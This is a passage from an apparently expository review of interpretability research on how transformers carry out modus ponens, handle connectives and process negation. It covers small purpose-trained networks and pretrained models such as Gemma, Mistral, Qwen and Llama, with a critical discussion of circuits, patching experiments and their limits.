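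These figures include combinations that do not form a chain. A network could store only those that do and answer "false" otherwise, like the table network described earlier. For two steps it needs one entry for each pair of letters x and y, or 26 × 25 = 650 entries. Each entry checks that x is the starting letter, that x→y is among the rules, and that another rule begins with y. Three steps need 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 entries. The MLP layers in these networks have 3,072 neurons each, and a layer can compute many more ANDs than it has neurons when few inputs are on at once. Growth in the number of combinations therefore doesn't explain the failure by itself.

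The result for the letter p is also hard to interpret. Every problem can be solved from either end, and p can belong to only one of the two chains, so a network could always use the other one. Even a table that worked only from the starting letter, and guessed whenever p was in that chain, would score about 86%. The 7% of problems the network got wrong are also weak evidence against a general matching procedure. The input weights for p were never trained, so even a network with a perfectly general procedure might fail to recognise the letter from its random vector.

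Some evidence from inside the networks counts against the idea that they store a table of particular rules. In a three-layer network with one head per layer, the first head attended to whichever rule came third in the text, and the later heads usually attended to rules or facts that shared a letter with that rule. A head that can follow any shared letter is closer to the matching network's comparator than to a table.

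Ablation results suggest something similar. In a network with three layers and four heads per layer, removing one head of the second layer reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 50%, while removing any other head of that layer made no difference. If each head had detected its own set of rules, removing one should have caused errors only on problems that contained those rules. Removing the last MLP layer also reduced accuracy to about 51%. This is consistent with the claim that the MLP checks the chain, but the network would fail in the same way if that layer only turned a finished result into an answer.

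The examples in the table suggest another shortcut. Every true problem consists of three chains with two rules each, while every false one has chains of one, four and one. A network could ignore the starting and final letters and check whether any rule has a neighbour on both sides, as o→g does. This might explain why Pirozelli and Cozman's three-layer network answered correctly even when its attention began at a leftover rule and never reached either end, a result that puzzled them. An experimenter could test this by changing the length of the leftover chain while keeping both ends the same.

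### "And" and "or" in three layers

None of these tasks has a rule with two conditions. *A Implies B* studies small transformers trained on a longer version of the puzzle from the first section, and this version includes such a rule. In one example, the rules are "K implies D", "V implies E", "D or E implies A", "P implies T" and "T implies S". K and P are true, V is false, and the question is whether A is true. The network must write a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, here "K true". If the rule for A used "and" instead of "or", the proof would have to begin with V, the fact that stops A from following.

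The smallest network to get every token of every test answer right had three layers with three attention heads each and no MLPs. It learned from two million problems with 80 different letters. The researchers focused on how it predicts the first letter of the proof.

By the second layer, the network represents which kind of chain the question is about as a vector that points one way for the plain chain (P, T, S) and roughly the opposite way for the chain with the connective. If the question is about S, the second layer already holds the answer, P, at the position of the question. A linear probe could read P there with over 97% accuracy, and the third layer retrieves it by placing more than 90% of its attention on that position.

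If the question is about A, the second layer holds only a partial answer. A probe trained to find the right first letter always picked a true letter when the connective was "or" and a false one when it was "and", but not always from the right chain. In the example, it could pick K or P. The third layer finds that K and V begin the right chain, and K is the only letter that meets both requirements. The researchers suspect that the network combines the information in this way but have not fully confirmed it.

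When they subtracted the vector that distinguishes the two chains while the network worked on a question about the plain chain, the network gave the correct first letter for the other chain. Adding the vector in the opposite case moved the third layer's attention to the question, but the network failed to produce the plain chain's first letter more than 90% of the time. That letter was not available because the earlier layers compute the plain chain's answer only when the question is about that chain. The vector therefore controls where the third layer attends, but not what information the earlier layers have put there.

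In this network, a layer that selects facts also helps choose the first word of the proof. The researchers contrast this with a more modular design in which separate components find the rule, process the facts and make the decision.

### Matching and copying as a form of modus ponens

An induction head that completes "if A then" compares A with the condition of every rule in the prompt and copies the conclusion of the rule that matches. This lookup is one way of carrying out modus ponens, and the imaginary matching network worked the same way. By Pirozelli and Cozman's own standard, a lookup counts as step-by-step inference, because the explicit algorithm they use as that standard takes the current letter, finds where it occurs next, and moves to the letter after it. Matching and aggregation instead stores combinations of particular rules in the weights, so the network has to learn each combination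 separately.

The five tests measure what each network does beyond giving right answers. The two-layer network does well on generality because the same head handles every rule, whatever its letters. But patching between problems with different letters would be better evidence of this than attention patterns.

The network also distinguishes the two directions of a rule. In almost every chain, some letter is the conclusion of one rule and the condition of another. For example, B is in both `A>B` and `B>C`, and after B the network must go on to C, not back to A. Brinkmann and colleagues' network searches from conclusions to conditions, but it does not affirm the consequent, because it does not infer 5 from 9. It looks for a route and then writes the links in their valid direction. In both cases the rules always have the same word order, so nobody knows how the networks would handle "B if A".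 Pirozelli and Cozman's problems can't test direction, since a network may solve them from either end.

Networks that write out their intermediate steps differ most from those that don't in how they chain inferences. The two-layer network writes B and then looks B up, so a wrong letter in its output should send it along a different chain. Maltoni and Ferrara did not test this, though it would be easy to do. Brinkmann and colleagues' network needs a new head for each link, and their patches on register tokens confirm that the partial paths stored there affect the answer on long routes.

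Maltoni and Ferrara's task and the other two with single-condition rules cannot show whether a network distinguishes conditionals from other connectives. An induction head continues any repeated pair of tokens, and every pair in Maltoni and Ferrara's prompts is a conditional. If a prompt also contained "A or B", a network that only looked up what had followed A might write B, although B does not follow from A and "A or B".

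Only the three-layer network had to respond to a change of connective. The researchers ran the same problem with "and" and "or" exchanged, and used the second layer's activation at the answer position from that run to replace the original one. Accuracy fell from 100% to 71%. Exchanging the words changes the correct first letter only when K and V have different truth values. If they differ in half of the problems, a network that relied entirely on this activation would have fallen to about 50%. The third layer therefore uses the connective recorded there, but probably also gets some information about it by another route.

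The four tasks use letters and numbers with no real-world meaning, so they cannot show whether the believability of a conclusion affects a network's answers.

### Why the verdicts differ

The results look less contradictory when they are set beside what each network had to produce:

| Study | Steps needed | Required output | Layers | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltoni and Ferrara | 1 to 5 | chain, then verdict | 2 | about 100% |
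| Maltoni and Ferrara | 1 to 5 | verdict only | 6 | close to guessing |
| Pirozelli and Cozman | 2 | verdict only | 2 to 6 | over 99% in most runs |
| Pirozelli and Cozman | 3 | verdict only | various | failed |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | up to 15 | path | 6 | 99.7% |
| *A Implies B* | 2 | proof | 3 | 100% |

Written steps are the most likely explanation for the difference, because Maltoni and Ferrara obtained both outcomes on the same task. Training on a written chain corrects the network at every letter, while training on a verdict provides only a single yes or no for the whole problem.

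That does not explain why the tree network learned to find its first node, which requires completing the whole search before it writes any output. Maltoni and Ferrara suggest that the path works as a curriculum. The last nodes of a path are close to the goal and easy to predict, and short paths need only a few steps. In their training runs, the network mastered these cases first and presumably extended the same mechanism to harder ones. Pirozelli and Cozman's three-step networks trained on problems of a single depth with one-bit answers, so they had no easier cases to learn first.

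The failure at three steps therefore more likely comes from the training than from a limit of transformers. Vompa and Tammet's networks, trained on both direct answers and written solutions, gave accurate direct answers at twice that depth. Training Pirozelli and Cozman's networks on a mixture of one-, two- and three-step problems would be a simple test. The studies also differ in the type of transformer, the amount of data and the form of the problems, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

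### From small networks to pretrained models

Purpose-trained networks can use regularities that ordinary language lacks. In Maltoni and Ferrara's prompts, conditions always occupy the same positions, so the network can identify a condition by its position. Brinkmann and colleagues went further and gave the same node different tokens at the start and end of a link, though the later replication showed that the network did not need this. A language model has to find the condition in sentences with varied structures, often with names that take up several tokens.

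The choice of network also limits what these studies can show. Analysts usually pick the smallest network that solves the task and study the runs that succeeded. Brinkmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which small changes to the training settings produced quite different algorithms for the same problem. A mechanism found in one small network is therefore one possible solution, and a large model may use another.

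Pretraining could also make rule lookup easier to learn. Language models develop induction heads from ordinary text, without any training on logic, and could apply them to conditionals in a prompt. But the same heads serve many other purposes, and the model has to distinguish "if A then B" from every other way A and B can occur together.

*A Implies B* also examines pretrained models on a shorter version of the puzzle. It finds separate groups of attention heads for separate stages of the problem, and little processing of the rules and facts before the question appears. The researchers had expected larger models to mix the stages together, as their three-layer network did.

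## Circuits for "if A then B" in pretrained language models

*A Implies B* mainly studies three pretrained models: Gemma-2-9B, Google's Gemma-2-27B (about 27 billion weights), and Mistral-7B (about 7 billion), from the French company Mistral AI. None of them was trained specifically for logic puzzles. Their weights are public, so researchers can patch their activations, which outsiders cannot do with commercial models such as ChatGPT.

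The running example is again the five-letter puzzle with the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". A and D are true, B is false, and the question is about C. The model answers with a short proof that begins with the relevant fact. Other puzzles use different letters, or "and" in place of "or". In the "or" puzzles, D is always true, because otherwise A would be the only true letter and a model could pick it without reading the question.

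Gemma-2-27B wrote the correct proof for 86% of puzzles with either connective. The researchers analysed the two smaller models only on "or", because those models did worse on "and". Gemma-2-9B solved about 83% of the "or" puzzles and Mistral about 70%. In a sample of 400, Mistral was right on 96% of questions about the single-condition rule, but only 70% of those about the "or" rule. When a model failed on the "or" rule, its proof always began with the wrong fact, such as B when only A was true. Guessing between A and B would be right at least half the time, so Mistral seems much better at finding the rule than at choosing the fact.

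### From the question to the first letter

To find the heads involved, the researchers used the counterfactual prompt that asks about E instead of C, which changes the correct first letter from A to D. They patched one component at a time, and a few heads had large effects. On the scale where 1 means the preference changes completely from A to D, the MLP layers mostly scored below 0.1, apart from the first. Earlier researchers had found that the first MLP layer acts mainly as part of the step that turns tokens into vectors.

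In Gemma-2-9B, 13 heads stood out, and the researchers sorted them into four families:

| Family | Heads (layer.head) | Position of the head | What it mainly attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule locating | 19.11, 21.7, 22.5, 23.12 | C in the question | the C that ends "A or B implies C" |
| Rule moving | 20.7, 23.6, 24.15 | last token of the prompt | C in the question and the two tokens after it |
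| Fact processing | 24.5, 25.7, 26.0, 26.12 | last token of the prompt | "A is true" |
| Decision | 28.12, 30.9 | last token of the prompt | the letter A |

The process starts at the C in the question, where the rule-locating heads attend to the C at the end of the rule. This second C comes after the words "A or B implies", so earlier layers can already have gathered information about the whole rule there. The heads copy this information to the question.

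The model predicts the first letter of its answer at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". The rule-moving heads move information about the rule from the question to this colon. Excluding attention to the solved examples, head 23.6 puts about half of its attention on the letter in the question, roughly five times as much as on any other position. Patching this head's values had a large effect, while patching its queries and keys did not, which fits its fixed attention pattern.

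Once the rule has reached the colon, the fact-processing heads can use it to select a fact. Head 26.12 places about 60% of its attention on the sentence "A is true". Heads 24.5 and 25.7 also attend to the question and the colon, so they may be combining the rule with the facts, but the researchers have not confirmed this. The decision heads then attend to the letter A wherever it appears in the rules and facts. When the model answers correctly, head 30.9 places about 80% of its attention on a single token, the correct letter, and the model writes A.

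The model then has to write out the rule. Patching at that point showed that Gemma-2-9B and Mistral reuse their rule-locating and decision heads to find the rule's text.

Two more counterfactual prompts tested these roles. In one, the researchers swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged. They then inserted the keys at the rules from this prompt into the run on the original prompt. A head that uses these keys to find the rule should now attend to the wrong position, and the answer should get worse. In Gemma-2-9B, the largest effects came from three of the four rule-locating heads and from head 17.9, which is not among the 13.

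The other counterfactual swapped the truth values of A and B, which changed the correct first letter from A to B. In Mistral, the only keys at the facts with a strong effect were those used by the fact-processing heads of layer 16. Patching these keys moved the preference about a third of the way from A to B. Patching the keys of the decision heads had little effect, but patching the query of one decision head moved the preference by more than a quarter. The decision heads therefore seem to receive the truth values from earlier heads, not directly from the facts.

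### What the 94% measures

These patches change one component at a time. To test whether the 13 heads are sufficient together, the researchers let only those heads respond to the original question about C. They fixed all other heads to their activations from the run where the question names E, and measured A's lead over D as a share of its normal value. A result of 1 would mean that the 13 heads fully restore the preference for A, and −1 that the model prefers D as strongly as it normally prefers A. They tested a similar circuit of 14 heads in Mistral:

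| Heads free to respond to the original question | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Circuit without rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Circuit without rule-moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Circuit without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Circuit without decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

The whole circuit restores nearly all of the preference, although it contains only some of Gemma-2-9B's 672 attention heads. Removing any one family of heads destroys most of the effect, so each family is necessary to the circuit. The effect is smallest for the fact-processing heads, without which Gemma-2-9B still slightly prefers A to D.

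This is less surprising than it looks, because a model can choose between A and D without using the facts. It only has to link A to the rule about C and D to the rule about E. The facts matter for choosing between A and B, where the models make mistakes, but the test does not compare those two letters. A circuit that gave A and B equal scores could still get a result near 1.

Swapping the truth values does compare A with B, and it identifies heads outside the circuit. In Gemma-2-9B, head 23.13 was sensitive to the truth values, and head 27.15 strongly affected the answer. The researchers suspect that head 27.15 moves information about the facts, but lacked the computing resources to check. They did not run a sufficiency test for the choice between A and B, so the 94% shows that the 13 heads are enough to switch between the two rules, but not to solve the puzzle.

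The test also cannot rule out that the model works on the rules and facts before it reaches the question. Because the question comes last, all activations before it are the same in both runs. If the model had already inferred C by then, the 13 heads could retrieve the result. The researchers call the models "lazy" because the circuit becomes active mainly after the question appears, but changing the question can only reveal components that respond to it.

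The test also does not rule out that MLP layers carry out part of the circuit's inference, because the researchers left them free to respond to whatever the 13 heads supplied. Patching MLP layers one at a time gave low scores, so any single layer is unlikely to play a large role, but several layers together might.

Gemma-2-27B has the same four families, though its fact-processing heads partly bypass the decision heads and affect the output more directly. It also has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". The researchers studied this model less thoroughly because of the cost. Similar families appear in all three models, which suggests that ordinary pretraining tends to produce them, although two of the models come from the same series.

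### Formulas with one and two steps

The puzzle in *A Implies B* has one form of rule and needs a single step of inference. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of formulas in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each prompt, they state some facts, define a letter by a formula and ask for the letter's truth value. For example, if A is true, B is false and C is defined as "not A or not B", the correct answer for C is true. The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning.

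The formulas fall into 11 categories, each named after a law of propositional logic. De Morgan's law, for example, states that "not (A and B)" is equivalent to "not A or not B". A model can evaluate "not A or not B" without applying this law, because it only needs the truth values of A and B and the meanings of "not" and "or". The experiments test how models evaluate connectives, but they do not involve modus ponens because none of the 11 categories contains a conditional.

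Two-step problems add an intermediate letter. For example, if A is true and B is false, and C means "not (A and B)", then C is true. The question might be about "C or D". Each problem comes in two orders, with the facts before or after the formula and the question.

Every problem has a counterfactual copy with the opposite answer, usually because one fact has changed. Chen and colleagues analysed only the pairs that a model answered correctly in both versions. The table gives percentages:

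| Model | Facts first: original right | Facts first: both right | Formula first: original right | Formula first: both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 38.4 | 60.3 | 37.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1 | 35.1 | 66.7 | 40.0 |

The restriction makes patching easier to interpret, because there is a right answer to restore. It also means that the results cover only successful reasoning, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. But a model that guessed independently on every prompt would get both versions right 25% of the time, which is not far below the figures for Llama and Mistral. Their remaining pairs may therefore include many that were correct only by luck.

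### Staged computation

To find the layers where each part of the prompt matters, Chen and colleagues replaced the attention and MLP outputs at one part, in one layer, with their average over the whole prompt. Replacing them at the facts did the most harm in early layers, at the formula in middle layers, and at the question in late layers. A few early layers mattered for all three parts. The order was the same in all four models, in one-step and two-step problems, and regardless of which part came first in the prompt.

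Some of this order would appear in almost any task. Even to copy the word "True" from a fact to its answer, a model has to move information from the fact to the end of the prompt, so damage to the fact matters in early layers and damage near the end matters in later ones. The reversed prompts are more informative because they put the facts after the formula. The facts still matter in earlier layers, so the stages do not simply follow the order of the text.

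However, the middle stage cannot be the same computation in both orders. When the facts come first, the positions in the formula can attend to them, so the model could calculate the formula's truth value there. When the formula comes first, those positions cannot attend to the facts, so the model has to calculate the truth value at a later position. The stages show when the model needs each part of the prompt, but two different procedures could produce them.

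With the facts first, patching a single position restored the right answer best at the word "True" or "False" in early layers, at the last token of the formula in middle layers, and at the last token of the question in late layers. The patches do not show whether the last token of the formula, in the middle layers, contains the finished truth value or the separate values of A and B for later layers to combine.

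### The return to the facts

The words "True" and "False" in the facts still had an effect after most of the information had moved elsewhere. Chen and colleagues call this "fact retrospection" and divide it into two parts. In the middle layers, the effect of patching moved from the truth values to tokens that refer to the variables. They interpret this as the letters in the formula receiving their truth values. In late layers, the truth values in the facts still had some effect, especially in two-step problems.

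A problem with the interpretation of the middle layers is that the shift was clearest when the formula came first. In that order, the letters in the formula cannot receive information from the facts that follow them, and Chen and colleagues point out that patching the formula then has no effect, by construction. The shift may well show information moving from the truth values to other positions, but these cannot be the letters in the formula.

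The evidence about late layers is better. Chen and colleagues grouped the problems by kind of formula and number of steps, and compared the difficulty of each group with the effect of restoring the truth values in late layers. The average correlation was 0.449 across the four models and two orders, and a permutation test gave p = 0.0004. Models thus tend to rely on the original facts into later layers when the problem is harder. They may be checking the facts again, or they may take more layers to combine them.

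Chen and colleagues also sorted heads into three kinds by their attention patterns. Splitting heads attend to the commas between parts of the prompt, transmission heads collect information within a part, and fact-retrieval heads attend to the words "True" and "False". In Qwen3-8B, when the prompt gives the facts first, these three kinds include 370 of the model's 1,152 heads, a much less selective set than the 13 heads in Gemma-2-9B.

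Removing the 64 most important fact-retrieval heads from Qwen3-14B, by replacing their outputs with averages, lowered the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one by 0.74. Removing 64 transmission heads lowered it by 0.72 and 64 splitting heads by 0.39, while removing 64 random heads from outside these groups made almost no difference. But Chen and colleagues had selected heads whose removal harmed the answer before sorting them into groups. The comparison with random heads therefore confirms that the selected heads matter on new prompts, but not that they matter because of their assigned roles.

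The separation was also much less clear in the other models. In Llama, removing just eight heads of any kind lowered accuracy to about the same level, and removing more made no further difference. Mistral lost a lot of accuracy even when Chen and colleagues removed random heads.

### Circuits for written deductions

Models that write out their steps can solve longer problems, so Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, looked for the heads involved in writing a deduction. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4. Solved examples taught the models a compact notation. If V is an established letter and Rule 8 is "if V then N", the model writes

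`F(KB['V'], Rule8) => 'N'`

and adds N to the list of established letters before it takes the next step.

Nguyen and colleagues first looked for tokens in these proofs that the models gave a probability below 0.8. Most involved one of three decisions: which established letter to use, whether to add a second letter before closing the bracket, and which rule to apply. They built counterfactual prompts for each decision. To test the decision about a second letter, for instance, they changed the rules so that N followed from V and B together instead of from V alone. The model should then write B instead of closing the bracket.

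They patched each head by inserting its activation from the original run into the altered run, then measured how much this raised the probability of the original token. Patching at the changed facts or rules identified heads that read the information, and patching just before the decision identified heads that use it. The reading heads were mostly in earlier layers. In Llama, a single head raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points, and in the Qwen models the best head raised it by more than 12.

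The heads that match a rule's conditions with the established letters were in the middle layers. The heads that follow the search strategy in the solved examples were in later layers, and the heads that select the letter and the rule were later still. When the examples switched from exploring all the nearest conclusions first to following one chain as far as it goes, the letter the model should choose next also changed. Many heads contributed to several decisions. For example, three heads in layers 10 and 11 of Llama read facts, rules and rule conditions.

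Nguyen and colleagues then set the output of the five most important heads for each role (eight in Phi-4) to zero. The reading and deciding heads make up about 1% of a model's heads for one decision and about 3% for all three. For comparison, they removed a random 3% of heads and averaged the results over three runs.

On new problems in the same notation, Qwen3-8B got about 65% of its steps right with all heads intact, and Llama about 50%. Removing the heads for a single decision lowered accuracy more than removing three times as many random heads, and removing the heads for all three decisions brought every model's accuracy close to zero. The results were similar on ProntoQA and ProofWriter, two benchmarks of deductive problems in simple English. Without these heads, Phi-4 scored 44.6% on ProntoQA, which has two possible answers, and 29.2% on ProofWriter, which has three. Nguyen and colleagues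 attribute these scores to guessing, because the models still followed the written format but no longer produced correct steps.

They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. Removing the heads for one decision did about as much harm there as removing random heads, but removing all three sets did substantially more. Nguyen and colleagues take this to mean that models use deductive heads for general knowledge questions too. The heads could equally be general-purpose heads for finding and copying information, which deduction needs more than most tasks do. If removing them also ruined a lookup task in the same notation, such as finding people's telephone numbers in a list, there would be little reason to call the heads logical.

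### Where the conclusion is drawn

All of these circuits find information in the prompt and bring it to the place where the model needs it. Modus ponens needs this, but it also requires the model to draw the conclusion. In *A Implies B*, the researchers patched the models before the first letter of the proof and, in some experiments, before the rule. The conclusion comes only after both. The right first letter often does not depend on whether the conclusion follows:

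| Rule | Facts | First letter of the proof | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| D implies E | D is true | D | E is true |
| D implies E | D is false | D | E is undetermined |
| A or B implies C | A is true, B is false | A | C is true |
| A or B implies C | A and B are false | A | C is undetermined |
| A and B implies C | A is true, B is false | B | C is undetermined |

For the rule "D implies E", a model can always start with D and then look up its truth value. An attention head that locates D identifies the relevant premise but does not determine whether E is true.

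A model that correctly chooses A over B in the "or" case has not necessarily inferred C. It must find the rule for C and a true condition of that rule, which are enough for C to follow, but it might only have learned that proofs about "or" rules begin with a true letter when there is one. It would then choose A before it had worked out anything about C. To find out how the model reaches the conclusion, an experimenter could let it write the fact and the rule, then patch the activations just before it writes "true" or "undetermined". The counterfactual prompt would change only D, from true to false.

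Nguyen and colleagues' notation gives the conclusion its own position, the letter N after the last arrow. They left this position out of their search because the models were nearly always confident there. Once a model has written V and Rule 8, it only needs to find Rule 8 in the prompt and copy the letter after "then". As with the induction head in the small two-layer network, this copying can carry out modus ponens, provided that the model copies the letter only when V satisfies the rule. An experimenter could test this by writing a step with the wrong premise, such as K with Rule 8, and letting the model continue. If the model still wrote N, it would be copying the conclusion of whichever rule appeared in the step, and the inference would depend entirely on the earlier choice of a matching premise and rule.

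In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the first word the model outputs is the truth value, so their patches do measure effects on the conclusion. These experiments therefore come closest to locating where a truth value emerges, but only for formulas without "if". Chen and colleagues also found that MLP layers matter, but they say they do not know what those layers compute. An MLP layer might represent the facts, apply a connective or combine the results.

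### Whether the circuits pass the five tests

The studies cover different parts of the five tests for implementing a rule of inference:

| Test | *A Implies B* | Chen and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism for different content | same heads for randomly chosen letters | same stages for 11 kinds of formula | same heads needed on two other benchmarks |
| Sensitivity to the connective | "and" and "or" exchanged in Gemma-2-27B | connectives varied, but pairs nearly always differ in a fact | a second condition added to a rule |
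| Direction of the conditional | not tested | no conditionals | not tested |
| Use of a conclusion in the next step | one step only | two steps, but no separate test of the intermediate value | many written steps, but no test that replaces a derived letter |
| Independence from believability | letters only | letters only | not varied |

The evidence is strongest for generality, because the letters vary from puzzle to puzzle and heads that stored particular rules could not have produced such consistent effects. But each patch in these studies came from a prompt very similar to the original, usually with the same letters. Nobody transferred a match signal from one argument to another with different letters to test whether the model would then draw the second argument's conclusion.

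None of these experiments swapped the two sides of a conditional, so they cannot show whether the circuits distinguish modus ponens from affirming the consequent. The rule-locating heads attend to the conclusion of the rule, but this does not show that they distinguish conclusions from conditions. In the running example, apart from the solved examples, C appears only once before the question, at the end of its rule. A head that simply attended to an earlier copy of the same letter would therefore attend to the same place.

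*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tested sentences of the form "if x, then z" by replacing the activations for z with those for a different consequent. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the consequent was settled only after the middle layer. In a DeepSeek model with 22 layers, it was settled within the first four. This locates the layers that process the consequent, but the experiment did not swap the antecedent and the consequent.

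Reversing the conditional in the puzzle would be a direct test. When D is true, E follows from "D implies E" but is undetermined under "E implies D". If a rule-locating head only matches letters, it will find E in both prompts, and some other component has to account for the difference in the answer. Patching between the two prompts could locate that component. Adding a prompt with "E if D" would show whether the component responds to the direction of the conditional or only to the order of the letters.

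## Searching for "not", "and" and "or" inside language models

Other experiments look for a single connective, most often "not". Researchers have good evidence that models represent the word and that it affects their answers, but much less evidence that a component computes its truth function or that models use it in inferences.

One reason is that most experiments on "not" ask a model to name something, for example by completing "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The model can answer correctly by avoiding words like "frog" and "newt", without judging whether any statement is true.

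### Two ways to process "not"

A model can complete "The Colosseum is in the country of" by adding up clues, because "Colosseum" and "country" each make "Italy" more likely. "Not" doesn't work this way, because it doesn't make any particular answer more likely on its own. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model could combine "not" with the word that follows, as in "not an amphibian". In suppression, the model raises the scores for animal words in general and lowers those for amphibians. In construction, it forms a new representation of "not an amphibian", which raises the scores for words such as "mammal".

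They tested these hypotheses on 648 pairs of prompts, made from 162 questions in four wordings. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the negation, and each pair has two candidate answers, one correct for each prompt.

In Llama-3.1-8B, information about "not" reaches the phrase it negates within the first few layers. Zhou and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token of the negated phrase, reduced it to two dimensions and trained a linear classifier to predict whether the phrase came from a negated prompt. By layer 4, the classifier was almost always right. Because "not" comes earlier in the prompt, attention heads must have carried the information to that token.

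In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) traced how "not" affects the answers of Google's Gemma 3-12B to questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They did this by patching individual attention paths. The direct path from "not" to the last token of the prompt had little effect. "Not" mainly affected the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11. Those words and others then affected the last token in layers 22 to 25.

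At the last token, negation changed the residual stream in a similar way whatever the question was about. At layer 22, the changes for individual questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with the mean change, where 1 would mean the same direction. When Yoon and colleagues subtracted the mean change around layer 25, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The model therefore uses this direction, which the classifier could not show for Llama. But a direction shared by questions about Spain and France can only indicate that the question contains a negation, so something else has to determine which answer to exclude.

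### Excluding an answer or choosing a favourite

To find the heads that bring the negated phrase to the last token, Zhou and colleagues blocked attention in a few neighbouring layers at a time. The last token could then attend only to itself and to the first token of the prompt, which carries no useful information. Llama's accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when they blocked attention around layer 14.

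They then converted the attention output of each layer from 10 to 18 directly into scores for every token in the vocabulary, a method called the logit lens. Another language model judged whether the ten highest-scoring tokens fitted the negated phrase. In more than 80% of examples, at least one token fitted in at least one layer, such as "solid" for "not a gas" or "America" for "not in Asia". In more than 30%, the lowest-scoring tokens included one related to the phrase without "not", such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe". Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction.

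The two percentages are not directly comparable. Many more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", so the judge had more chances to find a match for construction. Some of the matches may also come from the rest of the prompt, since "animal" alone makes "mammal" more likely. Counting the same words on the affirmative prompts would show how much the negation adds.

Zhou and colleagues also looked for negation with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They inspected about 50 features for each of roughly 20 prompts and found 13 they could interpret, spread over eight prompts. After a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one feature raised the scores of "Windows" and ".exe". The features they describe represent possible answers, and none is a general feature for "not".

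In Gemma 3-12B, Yoon and colleagues found that negation changes how the model retrieves the original answer. Head 13 of layer 31 normally attends to words such as "Spain", which help it retrieve "Madrid". When the model avoided the original answer, the head's attention to these words fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. Other heads attended more to words such as "the capital of", which kept the answer in the right category. A small share of the MLP neurons promoted particular alternatives, such as "Paris".

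These neurons tended to promote the same alternatives within a category regardless of which answer the question excluded. For example, promoting "Paris" gives a right answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" but a wrong one to "What is not the capital of France?" A true representation of "not the capital of France" would exclude Paris.

The same doubt applies to Zhou and colleagues' constructed representations, because "solid" might just be the model's default alternative among states of matter. An experimenter could test this by asking separately for a state of matter that is not a gas, one that is not a liquid, and one that is not a solid. If "solid" is the default, it would appear in the first two answers and also tend to appear in the third, where it is wrong.

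Each study may still be right about its own prompts. Many of the phrases Zhou and colleagues negated have a familiar opposite, such as "inland" for "not near the ocean", but no single word means "not the capital of Spain". Zhou and colleagues also studied base models completing sentences, whereas Yoon and colleagues analysed models trained to follow instructions.

### Why models repeat the excluded answer

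The six open models Zhou and colleagues tested chose the right candidate for 92 to 97% of affirmative prompts but only 45 to 58% of negated ones. A typical error was choosing "bird" for an animal that cannot fly. Yet in at least 95% of the prompt pairs, adding the negation moved the two candidates' scores in the right direction. This is a weak requirement, because a model meets it even if the lead of "bird" only falls from 5 to 4.9.

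They attribute the errors to late attention heads that promote words associated with the negated word. To test this, they blocked attention at the last token from a chosen layer to the end of the model. Accuracy on negated prompts, in per cent, rose in all six models:

| Model | Unaltered | Late attention blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7 | 64.2 |
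| Gemma-2 | 49.7 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0 | 68.7 |

For each model, the table gives the result from the starting layer that worked best on these same prompts, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. That choice is unlikely to account for gains of 8 to 21 percentage points, but about a third of the answers were still wrong. In versions of OLMo-2 saved during training, accuracy on negated prompts fell early and then partly recovered. This suggests that the shortcut arises because the model learns the associations before it learns to override them.

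Yoon and colleagues found a weakness in the negation mechanism. They built 105,048 pairs of questions from six benchmarks and tested eight models. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question in 37 to 71% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%. Repetition was more common when the model was confident in the original answer, and when that answer was the alternative it ranked highest.

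Some of these errors may come from the strangeness of the questions. "What is not the capital of Spain?" has countless right answers, and anyone who asks it has probably made a typo. A model that answers "Madrid" may be answering the question the person seems to have meant.

When Gemma repeated an answer, its negation mechanism was still active but weaker. Head 31.13's attention to the words that retrieve the answer fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Yoon and colleagues then strengthened different parts of the mechanism in these failed cases. Removing everything the selected heads copied from those words changed only 5.1% of the repeated answers. Doubling the negation's effect on the selected neurons changed 41.4%, and doing both changed 42.4%. Incomplete suppression of retrieval therefore explains few of the failures, and the neurons mattered much more. However, Yoon and colleagues had selected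 the neurons for their effect on the gap between the two answers' scores, so some may work by lowering the original answer's score instead of raising an alternative's.

Further training can hide this weakness. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers raised the share of changed answers from 53.2% to 94.8% when the original answer was not the model's favourite alternative, but lowered it from 34.2% to 18.8% when it was. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to give a small set of stock alternatives. Yoon and colleagues' training method, which amplifies the change that negation already makes to the model's scores, raised both shares from their original levels, to 67.1% and 40.2% respectively.

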